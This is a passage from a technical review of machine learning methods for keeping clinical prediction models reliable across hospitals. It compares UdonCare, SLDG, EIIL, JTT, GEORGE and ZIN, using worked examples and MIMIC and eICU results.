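This example uses a simplified tree with four levels and 28 codes, invented purities, and $\alpha = 0.5$. Heart failure is at level 2, covers 12 codes, and has a purity of 0.90, so its score is $e^{0.90} + 0.5 \times \tfrac{12}{28} \times \tfrac{2}{4} = 2.46 + 0.11 = 2.57$.

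| Parent | Purity | Score | Children's scores | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure (12 codes) | 0.90 | 2.57 | Systolic 2.51, diastolic 2.51, combined 2.54 | Keep the parent |
| Acute rheumatic fever (7 codes) | 0.40 | 1.55 | With heart involvement 1.80, with chorea 2.04 | Keep the children |
| Hypertensive disease (9 codes) | 0.75 | 2.20 | Essential 2.63, secondary 2.09 | Undecided |

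For each undecided parent, UdonCare must choose between the parent and its children, so 20 undecided parents give more than a million combinations. UdonCare uses beam search, which considers the parents one at a time and keeps only the few best combinations so far. If it keeps five, it needs at most 200 comparisons. It ranks combinations by the silhouette score of the codes after compressing their vectors with UMAP.

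This search probably determines most of the grouping in the full tree. ICD-9 has more than 14,000 codes, so 12 codes would add less than 0.001 to the score for heart failure, and scores would depend almost entirely on purity. If each node's vector were the plain average of code vectors of equal length, a parent could never have a higher purity than all of its children. Most broad groups could then survive only as undecided cases. The adjustment for similar pairs may weaken this effect but is unlikely to reverse it.

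On MIMIC-III, UdonCare kept heart failure as one group and hypertensive disease as another, but divided acute rheumatic fever into several individual codes. Hu and colleagues consider this clinically sensible because rheumatic fever affects the heart in varied ways. Acute rheumatic fever is also rare in the United States, however, so its codes may have scattered vectors just because the network had few examples to learn from.

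### From groups of diseases to a prediction

A patient belongs to every group that contains at least one of their recorded diagnoses. For example, someone with heart failure and essential hypertension belongs to both corresponding groups. A small network, the domain encoder, converts the list of memberships into a vector $r$. Hu and colleagues train it to bring $r$ close to the average feature vector of patients with those memberships.

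UdonCare then removes the part of the patient's feature vector that is parallel to $r$, using the same orthogonal projection as ManyDG, and predicts the outcome from what remains. During training, a second classifier uses the full feature vector, and a penalty discourages differences between the two classifiers' predictions. As in SLDG, training starts with 40 passes through the data, followed by three rounds of 20 passes, with new groups in each round.

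A patient's group memberships come from their own diagnoses, so a new hospital needs no domain labels, but its diagnosis codes must match those in the tree. US records from after October 2015 use ICD-10, so a modeller with an ICD-9 tree has to translate the codes or switch to the ICD-10 tree.

### Results for UdonCare

Hu and colleagues included only patients with at least two admissions, which left 6,497 in MIMIC-III and 49,558 in MIMIC-IV. In MIMIC-III, the source patients had Medicare or Medicaid, the US public insurance programmes, and the target patients had private insurance. In MIMIC-IV, the target patients were those admitted in the most recent years. The table shows AUPRC as a percentage, so 15.90 is 0.159 on the scale used above.

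| Task | ERM | Best other method | UdonCare | UdonCare with treatment and drug hierarchies | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, death | 11.05 | 14.10 | 15.90 | 16.78 | 16.95 |
| MIMIC-IV, death | 3.97 | 6.06 | 6.81 | 7.21 | 8.46 |
| MIMIC-III, readmission | 63.45 | 68.63 | 71.17 | 72.31 | 74.42 |
| MIMIC-IV, readmission | 58.46 | 63.48 | 65.61 | 62.65 | 69.37 |

For deaths in MIMIC-III, UdonCare closed about 80% of the gap between ERM and the oracle. ManyDG was the best of the other methods in all four rows. UdonCare also did best at recommending drugs and predicting the diagnoses at a patient's next visit, though its lead was often smaller. For drug recommendation in MIMIC-III, it scored 78.16 and ManyDG scored 77.29.

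Hu and colleagues also tested drug recommendation after replacing UdonCare's grouping procedure with k-means, hierarchical clustering, or a standard tree-pruning method. K-means did worst, and the standard pruning came closest to UdonCare. This is more direct evidence for using the disease tree than the comparison with ManyDG, because only the groups changed.

Adding hierarchies of treatments and drugs did not improve results consistently. The main score rose in seven of the eight combinations of task and dataset, by up to 1.2 percentage points. But for readmission in MIMIC-IV it fell by 3.0 points, and the AUROC fell from 67.3% to 59.1%, below ERM's 60.6%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the extra hierarchies can separate patients who have the same disease but take different drugs. They recommend choosing the one hierarchy that best suits the task, such as a drug classification for drug recommendation.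 A modeller without target outcomes could not know in advance that readmission in MIMIC-IV would be the exception.

SLDG performed worse in Hu and colleagues' tests than in Wu and colleagues'. For readmission in the Midwest, Hu and colleagues report an AUPRC of 0.167 for SLDG, 0.175 for ManyDG and 0.184 for UdonCare. Wu and colleagues found that SLDG did much better than ManyDG in the same region, so neither ranking is certain.

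### Using group information or removing it

SLDG and UdonCare use the groups they find in nearly opposite ways. SLDG uses a separate classifier for each group, on the assumption that the same features can imply different risks in different groups. UdonCare treats group membership as a source of unwanted variation and removes part of that variation before making a prediction.

Separate classifiers work better in the earlier fever example. A classifier for viral infection and another for heart failure could each learn the correct risk of death, and those risks would still hold at a hospital with a different mix of patients. A model that lost all information about the diagnosis would give both groups the same average risk, which would be wrong wherever the mix changed.

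Removing the group information is better when the groups reflect how hospitals record patients. Suppose two hospitals use different codes for the same disease, and the codes are in different branches of the disease hierarchy. Separate classifiers for each branch would learn from only some of the patients, and might learn a difference between hospitals as if it were a difference between diseases. A model without the group information could treat these patients alike.

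UdonCare and SLDG differ less sharply in practice. UdonCare's projection, like ManyDG's, can leave some information about a diagnosis in place. SLDG's gate mixes several classifiers, so a patient near the boundary between two groups gets a blended prediction. Both methods beat ERM in their own tests, so some of the gain may come from what they share, such as repeated rounds of grouping and training.

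### Models that return a group of similar patients

Related work uses patient groups to make predictions more accurate or easier to explain. In these papers, a "cohort" is a group within a dataset rather than the whole set of patients under study. *Toward Cohort Intelligence* (2023) adds information about a patient's group to the features that an existing model has learned. *CohortNet* (2024) defines groups by patterns of features that a doctor can read, and reports AUPRC gains of 2.8% to 4.1% over other models on three health-record datasets. *NeuralCohort* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) looks for finer groups, and adding it to existing models raised their AUROC by up to 8.1%. These figures measure improvement in prediction, not whether performance drops less at a new hospital.

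In *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, Zheng (2026) proposes applying the idea to foundation models, which learn from large collections of records before being adapted to particular tasks. For each patient, the model would return a group of similar past patients and their outcomes, alongside or instead of a single risk estimate. In one illustration, the model returns 412 past patients, 78% of whom had the outcome within 48 hours. A doctor could ask how many of the 412 had advanced kidney disease, or restrict the group to those who did.

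Zheng expects such groups to help when a model moves to another hospital. Staff could focus local validation on groups that are common at the new hospital but were rare in the training data. They could also watch for changes in the mix of groups over time, which might give earlier warning than a fall in the model's overall performance. Zheng presents this as a hypothesis to test, as is the prediction that calibration will be worse for patients who resemble few earlier ones. It is not yet known how many groups a model should have, or how much two hospitals' groups must overlap before it is worth adapting the old model.

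Groups are less useful for any of these purposes if they change whenever someone retrains the model. *Let the Experts Speak* (2025) tests this for a survival model that, like SLDG, combines several specialised predictors. It assigns each patient to the predictor with the most influence on their result, then compares the groups from training runs that differ only in their random starting point. The adjusted Rand index was 0.36, where 1 means identical groupings and about 0 means unrelated ones. In one run, the eight groups ranged from 3 to 221 patients.

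Resampling the patients is another useful check. *Improving Patient Subtyping on Longitudinal Data using Representations from Mamba-based Architecture* (2026) does this 100 times on a dataset about children's weight management. A modeller could do the same with SLDG or UdonCare before giving the groups clinical names.

### Similar records, different relations

Even stable groups may be unsuitable for domain generalisation. Clustering finds patients with similar inputs, but methods such as IRM and VREx need groups that differ in how the inputs relate to the outcome. Clusters can differ in this way, as in the fever example when the diagnosis is recorded, but clustering does not guarantee it.

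A cluster number also adds no new information about a patient. If $c(x)$ is the cluster that an algorithm assigns to record $x$, then

$$P(y \mid x, c(x)) = P(y \mid x)$$

because anyone with the record can work out the cluster. Clusters can still help a model learn $P(y \mid x)$ from limited data, for example by making it pay more attention to a small group of patients. They can't replace a domain label that contains information missing from the record, and theory suggests that pooled data alone may not be enough to recover such a label.

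Clustering can fail badly in the earlier three-hospital example. With hospital labels, GroupDRO selected the physiological marker (25% error everywhere) over the test-order flag (10% error at hospital A, 30% at B). Suppose the labels are missing and the modeller clusters patients by the flag and the marker. There are four possible records, so k-means with four clusters puts each in its own cluster. If the flag's errors and the marker's errors are independent, the results are as follows.

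| Clusters | Share of source patients | Share from hospital A | Flag's error | Marker's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag and marker agree (two clusters) | 65% | 54% | 8% | 8% |
| Flag and marker disagree (two clusters) | 35% | 43% | 43% | 57% |

Every cluster is a fairly even mixture of the two hospitals, so the clusters barely capture the relevant difference between them. The marker is the better feature, but its highest error across clusters is now 57% and the flag's is 43%, so GroupDRO selects the flag. VREx does too, because the flag's error has a lower average and a lower variance. The four separate classifiers also follow the flag, because it is right more often than the marker when the two disagree in the source data. The model then fails at hospital C, as it does with ERM.

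Real records have many more features, and some may reveal a patient's hospital. The modeller could cluster on features that reflect how staff record and organise care, such as which codes they use and when they order tests, and leave out those that describe the illness. This would be the closest equivalent to clustering images by style. It would work better for differences between hospitals than for clinical groups like those in the fever example.

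Another option is to cluster patients by their inputs and assume that risk factors act differently in each cluster. *Targeted learning via probabilistic subpopulation matching* (2025), which studies long-term illness after COVID-19 in children, uses a mixture model to find groups with similar health before infection and matches these groups across several studies. It explicitly assumes that risk factors have the same effects within a group and clearly different effects between groups. A modeller can partly check this assumption by fitting a simple model in each cluster and testing whether the coefficients differ by more than chance. If they don't, the clusters are of little use as domains, though they may still describe the patients well.

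Outcomes can also help to form the groups. Zheng proposes training a model on "near misses", which are patients who look alike but have different outcomes, such as two people with similar illnesses only one of whom develops acute kidney injury. The training pushes their feature vectors apart, so that the groups depend on more than similar records. To find near misses, Zheng scores each pair of groups $c$ and $c'$ as

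$$\rho(c,c') - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(Y(c)\,\|\,Y(c')\big)$$

where $\rho$ measures how similar the patients are and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the distributions of their outcomes, $Y(c)$ and $Y(c')$, differ. The training uses the pairs with the highest scores. The minus sign seems to be a mistake, because with a positive $\beta$ it favours pairs with similar outcomes. If two pairs both have a similarity of 0.8 and their outcomes differ by 0.1 and 0.5, then with $\beta = 1$ they score 0.7 and 0.3, and the training would use the wrong pair. A plus sign would give 0.9 and 1.3.

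Even with the sign corrected, using near misses is risky. Two similar patients can have different outcomes because they belong to different latent domains, because the record omits something about one of them, or by chance. If training separates them regardless of the reason, the groups may reflect the outcome, and methods such as IRM could then discard features that work at every hospital.

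## Inferring groups from a model's errors, and the limits of doing so

A dataset without domain labels still contains outcomes, so researchers can see which patients an ordinary model gets wrong. If the model relies on a spurious feature, many of its errors will be on patients for whom that feature is misleading. Several methods use these errors in place of hospital labels, either to form groups or to give some patients more weight.

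In the three-hospital example, ERM selects the test-order flag over the physiological marker because the flag agrees with the outcome in 80% of the pooled patients and the marker agrees in 75%. The flag then fails at hospital C. A modeller without hospital labels could split the pooled patients by whether the flag agrees with the outcome.

| Group | Share of pool | Flag's error | Marker's error |
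|---|---|---|---|
| Flag agrees with outcome | 80% | 0% | 25% |
| Flag disagrees with outcome | 20% | 100% | 25% |

The marker's error is the same in both groups because the two features' errors are independent. A flagged patient's risk is 100% in one group and 0% in the other, so IRM and GroupDRO both reject the flag and keep the marker.

### Environment inference

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, automated this split. Their method, EIIL, has three steps:

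1. Train a reference model $\tilde\Phi$, usually with ERM.
2. Keep that model fixed and search for the division of patients into two environments that most violates IRM's constraint.
3. Train a new model with IRM or GroupDRO, using the two environments as domain labels.

The search in step 2 solves

$$\max_q \sum_{e \in \{1,2\}} \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1} \tilde R^e(w \cdot \tilde\Phi, q) \big\|, \qquad \tilde R^e(\Phi, q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(e)\,\ell(\Phi(x_i), y_i)$$

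where $q_i(e)$ is the probability that patient $i$ belongs to environment $e$. The gradient plays the same role as in IRM's penalty. For a flag model that predicts risks of 80% and 20%, a patient whose flag agrees with the outcome contributes −0.28 to the gradient, and a patient whose flag disagrees contributes +1.11. The objective is largest when each environment contains only one of these kinds of patient. The gradients are then −0.22 and +0.22, compared with −0.07 and +0.07 if the environments are the real hospitals.

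Inferred groups can expose a spurious feature more clearly than true group labels do. On Colored MNIST, EIIL reached a test accuracy of 68.4%, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the true environments and 13.8% for ERM. Creager and colleagues also altered a table of US census records so that race and sex predicted income one way in training and the opposite way in testing. EIIL scored 78.8% on this task and ERM 31.1%. Census records are more like health records than images are, but the shift was artificial.

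A faster version of EIIL compares patients with similar predicted risks and separates those who had the outcome from those who did not. If it puts everyone with the outcome in the same environment, whatever their predicted risk, IRM discards the marker too. Creager and colleagues note that several divisions can be equally good by their criterion. On a dataset of online comments, the fast version happened to separate the reference model's errors from its correct predictions, which is the useful division.

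### Clustering within each outcome

GEORGE, which Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, developed for images, starts from the feature vectors of a network trained with ERM. It clusters them separately for each outcome, in much the same way as SLDG clusters patients, and then trains a new network with GroupDRO:

$$\min_f \; \max_{c} \; \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i:\,\tilde z_i = c} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

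Here $\tilde z_i$ is the cluster of case $i$ and $n_c$ is the size of cluster $c$. All cases in a cluster have the same outcome, so IRM could not learn anything useful from these clusters, but GroupDRO can still use them because it requires only the average loss of each.

If the network's features mostly encode the flag, GEORGE finds four clusters in the hospital example, one for each combination of flag and outcome. The flag's error is 0% in two clusters and 100% in the other two, while the marker's is 25% in all four, so GroupDRO selects the marker. If the network's features encode the marker equally well, some clusters will contain only patients for whom the marker is wrong. The flag and the marker then both have a worst-cluster error of 100%, and GroupDRO has no basis for choosing between them.

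Sohoni and colleagues prove that GEORGE needs about as much data as GroupDRO with true group labels if each hidden group has its own Gaussian distribution in a feature space that the modeller can recover. In practice, GEORGE's performance depends heavily on which features are clustered. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, accuracy in the worst group was 40.3% with ERM, 53.7% with GEORGE, and 87.3% with GEORGE when the researchers clustered features from a network pretrained on a much larger image collection.

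GEORGE showed no gain on the one medical dataset in its paper, which covers skin lesions. For lesions that had needed a biopsy to diagnose, the AUROC was 0.875 with ERM, 0.876 with GEORGE and 0.875 with GroupDRO using the true groups. Because the true groups did not help either, poor clustering can't explain the result. These lesions are probably harder for any model to classify.

The clusters were still useful for evaluation. Almost half of the benign images contained a coloured patch, which made them easy to recognise, and in most runs GEORGE also separated out the benign lesions that had needed a biopsy. The model performed much worse on these harder cases, which the overall AUROC of 0.957 did not show.

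### Retraining on the errors

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, skip the grouping step. Their method, JTT, trains a model with ERM for a limited time and collects the cases it gets wrong in an error set $E$. It then trains a second model that gives those cases more weight:

$$\min_f \; \Big( \lambda \sum_{(x,y) \in E} \ell(f(x), y) + \sum_{(x,y) \notin E} \ell(f(x), y) \Big)$$

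In the hospital example, the error set contains the 20% of patients for whom the flag is wrong. With $\lambda = 2$, the flag's weighted error is $0.4/1.2 = 33\%$ and the marker's is still 25%, so JTT selects the marker. It does so for any $\lambda$ between 1.33 and 12. Above 12, the flag is wrong so often in the reweighted data that predicting the opposite of the flag is more accurate than using the marker, and the model learns that flagged patients do well. The weight therefore needs tuning.

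JTT improved worst-group accuracy on all four of Liu and colleagues' datasets. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird, worst-group accuracy was 72.6% for ERM, 86.7% for JTT and 91.4% for GroupDRO, which used the true groups.

### Robust optimisation over the worst fraction

Another approach is to minimise the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss among the fraction $\alpha$ of patients with the highest losses. *DORO* (2021) gives it in a form that is convenient for training:

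$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(f) = \min_{\eta} \Big\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell(f(x), y) - \eta,\, 0)\big] \Big\}$$

Only patients with a loss above the cut-off $\eta$ influence the model. If $\alpha$ is the share of patients in the smallest group, CVaR is at least as high as the average loss in the worst group, whichever patients belong to it. A low CVaR therefore guarantees a low average loss in every group.

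But that guarantee doesn't ensure a good choice between features. Hospitals A and B each supply half of the patients, so $\alpha = 0.5$. The flag is wrong for 20% of patients, all of whom fall in its worst half, so its error there is 40%. The marker's error in its own worst half is 50%. Both figures are valid upper limits on the true worst-hospital errors, which are 30% for the flag and 25% for the marker. CVaR selects the flag because its limit is lower, even though the marker has the lower worst-hospital error.

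On Waterbirds, CVaR reached 75.9% accuracy in the worst group, only slightly better than ERM. Liu and colleagues found that the set of high-loss images kept changing during training and sometimes included only 20% of the worst group. JTT's error set, which is fixed, included almost 90% of that group.

### Which methods still need group labels

JTT and CVaR need no group labels for training, but Liu and colleagues used validation data with group labels to choose the settings. Most of the benefit disappeared without those labels. The table gives accuracy in the worst group.

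| Method | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | Waterbirds, tuned on average | Celebrities, tuned on worst group | Celebrities, tuned on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| CVaR | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |

In the hospital example, the error on pooled validation patients is 20% with $\lambda = 1$ and 25% with $\lambda = 2$, so a modeller who compares these errors chooses $\lambda = 1$, which is the same as ERM. If the validation patients have hospital labels, the modeller can compare worst-hospital errors instead. These are 30% with $\lambda = 1$ and 25% with $\lambda = 2$, so the modeller chooses $\lambda = 2$.

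A small labelled validation set may be enough. On Waterbirds, JTT did as well with 119 labelled validation images as with the full set, though it dropped to 76.0% with half as many. A modeller could therefore ask a dataset's owner for the hospitals of a few hundred patients rather than of every patient. For CVaR, *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) warns that a small validation set can make tuning unstable, because $\alpha$ has to be close to the size of the smallest group.

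Creager and colleagues used labelled groups to tune EIIL on the online comments, and elsewhere mostly reused settings that earlier researchers had chosen with some validation data. GEORGE needs no group labels because it uses accuracy in the worst cluster to decide which version of the trained network to keep. On Waterbirds, its accuracy in the worst group was 76.2%, compared with 83.8% when the researchers used the true groups to make that decision.

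*Discovering environments with XRM* (2023) also avoids domain labels. It trains two models on random halves of the data and makes each imitate the confident mistakes that the other makes on data outside its own half, which increases their reliance on spurious features. It uses the number of imitated mistakes to choose the settings and the remaining mistakes to infer the environments.

### When the first model learns the stable feature

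All of these methods except CVaR assume that the first model relies mainly on the spurious feature. Suppose the marker agrees with the outcome in 85% of patients at every hospital instead of 75%. The ERM model then relies on the marker, so splitting patients by the model's errors makes the marker look like the spurious feature.

| Group | Share of pool | Flag's error | Marker's error |
|---|---|---|---|
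| Marker agrees with outcome | 85% | 20% | 0% |
| Marker disagrees with outcome | 15% | 20% | 100% |

The flag now looks stable and the marker looks unstable. IRM and GroupDRO select the flag, as does JTT when $\lambda$ exceeds 1.42. The resulting model is wrong for 80% of patients at hospital C, while the ERM model would have been wrong for 15%. With the real hospital labels, both IRM and GroupDRO would have kept the marker.

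Creager and colleagues found the same failure when they varied how reliably a digit's shape indicated the outcome in Colored MNIST. Colour agreed with the outcome in 85% of training images on average. EIIL did better than IRM when shape agreed with the outcome in fewer than 80% of images, but it failed when shape agreed in more than 90%, while ERM did well.

They suggest choosing a reference model whose performance drops sharply on validation data with the expected kind of shift, which again requires some knowledge of the domains. On Waterbirds, they had more success with a partly trained reference model, probably because networks learn easy features such as the background first. In health records, stable features such as age can be just as easy to learn as unstable ones such as a test-order flag.

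### Two explanations for the same data

The problem goes deeper than the choice of reference model. Here are two possible versions of the original hospital example.

| | Marker is stable | Flag is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Flag agrees at A and B | 90% and 70% | 80% and 80% |
| Marker agrees at A and B | 75% and 75% | 90% and 60% |

When the modeller pools the two hospitals, both versions give the same data. Both features agree with the outcome in 60% of patients, only the flag in 20%, only the marker in 15%, and neither in 5%. An algorithm that receives only these records and outcomes must treat the two versions alike, so it will choose the wrong feature in at least one of them. Adding more patients would not help, but adding a hospital column would, because it would reveal the differences between A and B.

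*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that this ambiguity is general. When data from several environments are pooled, a different process could have produced the same joint distribution $P(x,y)$ with a different set of stable features, including at least one that was spurious in the original process.

They also built a version of Colored MNIST in which colour is stable and shape is spurious. The table gives test accuracy.

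| Method | Environment labels? | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

ERM and EIIL each succeed in only one of the two versions, while IRM succeeds in both. A method without domain labels can still succeed on a particular dataset, but the theorem means that its success depends on an assumption that the pooled data can't confirm, such as EIIL's assumption that ERM has learned the spurious feature.

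### What a recorded variable has to provide

Lin and colleagues' solution is to infer the environments from an auxiliary variable $Z$, such as the time or place of recording. Their method, also called ZIN, learns a function $\rho(Z)$ that divides cases into $K$ environments:

$$\min_{w,\Phi} \; \max_{\rho,\, w_1, \ldots, w_K} \; R(w, \Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[ R_{\rho_k}(w, \Phi) - R_{\rho_k}(w_k, \Phi) \big]$$

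$R$ is the average loss, $R_{\rho_k}$ is the part from environment $k$, and $w_k$ is a predictor fitted to that environment alone. The term in brackets is large when a separate predictor would do much better than the shared one. ZIN searches for the division that maximizes this difference and for features that keep it small.

The method identifies the stable features $X_v$ if $Z$ meets two conditions. In both, $H(Y \mid \cdot)$ is the lowest average log loss that any model can achieve with the given information.

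- For every division $\rho$, $H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v)$. In other words, $Z$ adds nothing to the stable features.
- For every spurious feature $X_s$, some division $\rho$ gives $H(Y \mid X_s) - H(Y \mid X_s, \rho(Z)) \geq C$, where $C$ is a positive constant. In other words, $Z$ reveals that the feature's relation to the outcome varies.

The hospital number meets both conditions in the original example. Adding it to the marker leaves the lowest log loss at 0.562, while adding it to the flag reduces the lowest log loss from 0.500 to 0.468. The day of the week would probably fail the second condition, because each day's admissions would contain about the same mix of the two hospitals.

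The theorem also requires a flexible enough model, a suitable $\lambda$ and features that each add some information, and it assumes that combining a spurious feature with others doesn't remove the penalty on it. Lin and colleagues prove that ZIN can select the wrong features if either condition on $Z$ fails. They give no guarantee for general neural networks.

They advise against using a direct cause or effect of the outcome as $Z$. Few fields in a health record clearly meet this standard.

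| Field | Why it might work | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Admission date | Codes, equipment and test-ordering habits change over time | Better treatment lowers the risk of patients with the same record |
| Ward | Wards have different routines | Doctors may choose a ward because of signs of illness that the record omits |
| Monitor or software version | It affects the readings more than the patient's health | Every patient may have the same one |
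| Discharge destination | Hospitals use different facilities | It can depend directly on the outcome |

A poorly chosen auxiliary variable can make ZIN less accurate than EIIL, which uses none, if EIIL's assumption happens to hold. Lin and colleagues used satellite data to classify land cover in Africa with models trained on other continents. ZIN's accuracy was 66.1% with location as the auxiliary variable but 62.5% with climate, which helps to predict land cover directly. EIIL scored 64.8% and ERM scored 58.3%.

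A good auxiliary variable can nearly replace the domain labels. In a simulation where a spurious feature changed over time, ZIN used the time of each case and had an accuracy of 85.4% in the worst test environment. IRM with the true environments had 85.5%, ERM 57.3% and EIIL 16.8%.

### Other assumptions that could work

*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) argues that a modeller can't verify ZIN's conditions without further assumptions. It proposes instead that the stable and spurious parts of the data must keep the same order of strength in every environment. The hospital example breaks this requirement because the flag predicts better than the marker at A but worse at B. Hospitals with different testing routines could easily break it too.

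In *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, Tan, Yong and colleagues (2023) prove that, under certain conditions on the data, a method can learn the environments from attributes in the record that are independent of the outcome. This more optimistic result is compatible with Lin and colleagues' theorem because the conditions supply the missing information. A possible clinical example of such an attribute is a choice between two equivalent drug codes that varies by hospital but not with patients' health. Neither the flag nor the marker would qualify, because both predict the outcome.

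XRM solves the tuning problem but not the ambiguity. In the example with the 85% marker, both of its models would tend to learn the marker, so the groups inferred from their mistakes would reflect the marker instead of the flag.

Even true labels aren't always sufficient. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) finds that recovering the stable features is statistically impossible when the environments are too similar.

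### Rare events

Most of these methods come from image and text tasks where each outcome is fairly common. Clinical outcomes are often rare, and when they are, a model's errors are a poor guide to hidden groups.

Suppose 40 of 1,000 patients die and the model never predicts a risk above 50%, the usual threshold. The model is then wrong about exactly the 40 who died, so splitting patients by error is the same as splitting them by outcome, which makes every feature look unstable. JTT then only gives more weight to deaths. With $\lambda = 20$, the 40 deaths count as 800, and a model calibrated to the reweighted data predicts an average risk of 45% instead of 4%.

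Lowering the threshold can make most of the errors false alarms. If the model catches 80% of 40 deaths and raises a false alarm for 25% of 960 survivors, it misses 8 deaths and wrongly flags 240 survivors. Any groups based on these errors will mostly describe survivors who looked ill.

Liu and colleagues saw a mild version of this effect. Water birds made up 23% of the Waterbirds training images, and those on water backgrounds were 2.4 times as common in the error set as in the training data, even though the background was a correct clue for them. On the online comments, balancing the two outcomes did about as well as GroupDRO in the worst group. A modeller who tries JTT on a rare outcome should therefore compare it with ordinary reweighting by outcome.

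### Noisy outcomes

A patient can have a high loss through bad luck. If a perfect model gives 1,000 patients a 20% risk, about 200 of them will have the outcome, and those 200 may have nothing else in common. Recording errors can also raise the loss. If a patient is readmitted to a different hospital and the dataset misses it, a model that correctly predicted a high risk will appear to be wrong.

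Suppose the model is wrong for 40% of a hidden group of 500 patients and for 15% of the other 9,500. The group supplies 200 of the 1,625 errors, or 12%. JTT gives the group more weight overall, but most of the extra weight goes to other patients. The error sets were similarly mixed in Liu and colleagues' tests, where the worst group made up 19% of the set for Waterbirds and 2% for a language task.

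Minimizing CVaR can produce a useless model. In the original hospital example, with log loss, $\alpha = 0.4$ and a model that uses one feature, the worst 40% of patients include every patient for whom the feature points to the wrong outcome. These patients make up at least half of that 40%, so CVaR is lowest when the model predicts a 50% risk for everyone, which gives all patients the same loss.

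One partial remedy, *DORO*, modifies CVaR to make it less sensitive to outliers, but a small group of unusual patients can look like outliers too. Another, in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020), defines groups by their inputs, so a run of unlucky outcomes doesn't count as a group. This method suits a change in the mix of patients better than a change in what a patient's record implies about the outcome.

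### Tests on health records

The largest relevant test on health records used known groups rather than inferred ones. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) divided patients by age, sex, or race and ethnicity. They predicted death in hospital, long stays and 30-day readmission for 212,140 Stanford patients, and death in hospital for intensive care patients in MIMIC-III and eICU. They compared pooled ERM with separate models for each group, balanced sampling, model selection by worst-group performance, and five versions of GroupDRO.

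With few exceptions, pooled ERM did best overall, in the worst group and in each individual group. No method improved on it for predicting readmission. When predicting deaths at Stanford, GroupDRO slightly improved calibration among patients aged 75 to 90, but training on age groups made AUROC, calibration and loss worse for younger patients.

Differences in outcome rates partly explain this. At Stanford, 4.1% of patients aged 75 to 90 died, compared with 0.6% of those aged 30 to 44. A model that predicted the correct average for each group would have a log loss of 0.17 for the older patients and 0.04 for the younger ones. GroupDRO would concentrate on the older patients even though the model was no worse calibrated for them. Pfohl and colleagues tried subtracting the part of the loss that comes from the outcome rate. This version harmed performance the least in the age comparison, but it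 did not outperform ERM. Methods that look for high-loss patients without group labels have the same problem.

Small numbers also limit what such a study can detect. The Stanford cohort included 8,189 Black patients, of whom about 163 died, and only a quarter of the cohort was in the test set, which leaves about 40 deaths. With so few deaths, the study could easily miss a real improvement for this group. Pfohl and colleagues also used flexible models and large datasets, and they acknowledge that the alternatives might help more with simple models or small cohorts.

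Their result doesn't rule out a benefit from inferred groups, since age, sex and race may not be the divisions that matter. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) proves that training on an incomplete set of known groups can perform no better than ERM on an omitted group, or even worse. Pfohl and colleagues suggest evaluating methods that learn to identify the patients for whom a model performs poorly. For known groups, they recommend collecting data from more patients or recording additional features that make the outcome easier to predict.

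There is much less direct evidence for the unlabelled methods on health records. *Change is Hard* (2023) includes predicting death from MIMIC clinical notes in a benchmark that covers unknown groups, but points out that existing approaches still depend on labelled validation data. *Distributionally Robust Survival Analysis* (2022) extends robust optimisation to models of the time until an event, for cases where the modeller can't list every group in advance.

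A safer use of a model's errors is to decide where to test it. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* describes AFISP, which searches for groups that clinicians can interpret and in which a model performs badly. AFISP found significant disparities in a model that predicts patient deterioration. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) compares automatically discovered groups with the usual ones based on recorded details such as age and sex. It averages over several random starting points because the discovered groups vary from run to run.

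A wrongly inferred group does less harm in an audit like this than in training, because a doctor can inspect the group before anyone changes the model. The modeller should find the groups in one set of patients and measure performance in another, because a search for high losses will always pick out some patients whose losses were high by chance. If chance alone produced a group, the model should do no worse on it in the new sample than on other patients.

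## Testing whether a method generalises

On eICU records, IRM did better than ERM at predicting readmission in the Midwest but no better at predicting deaths in the South. ManyDG did worse than SLDG in one paper and better in another. Some of this disagreement comes from differences between datasets, and some from how researchers chose test patients and tuned each method.

### Choosing what to hold out

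The held-out patients should differ from the training patients in the way the model's future patients will. This means holding out whole hospitals if new hospitals will use the model, or the latest period if it will stay where it was trained. A hospital that buys a model faces both changes, so the closest test uses recent patients from held-out hospitals.

No patient should appear in both the source and target data. In the MIMIC-IV cohort of Wu and colleagues, the patient counts for the four periods add up to 158,686, but the whole cohort has only 156,549 patients. Some patients therefore have visits in more than one period, and probably some have visits in both source and target. A model may do well on these patients because it has already learned from their earlier visits. Hu and colleagues avoided this by keeping each patient in only one group. Zhang and colleagues mention a more serious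 case, an earlier pneumonia study whose training and test domains overlapped so much that it did not really test the model on a new domain.

Every step that learns from data should use only source patients. This includes training the model, choosing the values that fill gaps in the records, and forming any patient clusters.

The modeller should also choose the held-out sites before comparing methods, or rotate through all of them. Wu and colleagues held out the Midwest, which had the largest gap in a pilot study. This is a reasonable way to study a severe shift, but it can't show how much a method helps in a typical region. The largest of several noisy gap estimates also tends to be too high. Judging by the standard deviations in the paper, the overestimate could be about 0.02 in AUPRC if all four regions had the same true gap and the pilot used the same test patients, which is small compared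 with the measured gap of 0.115.

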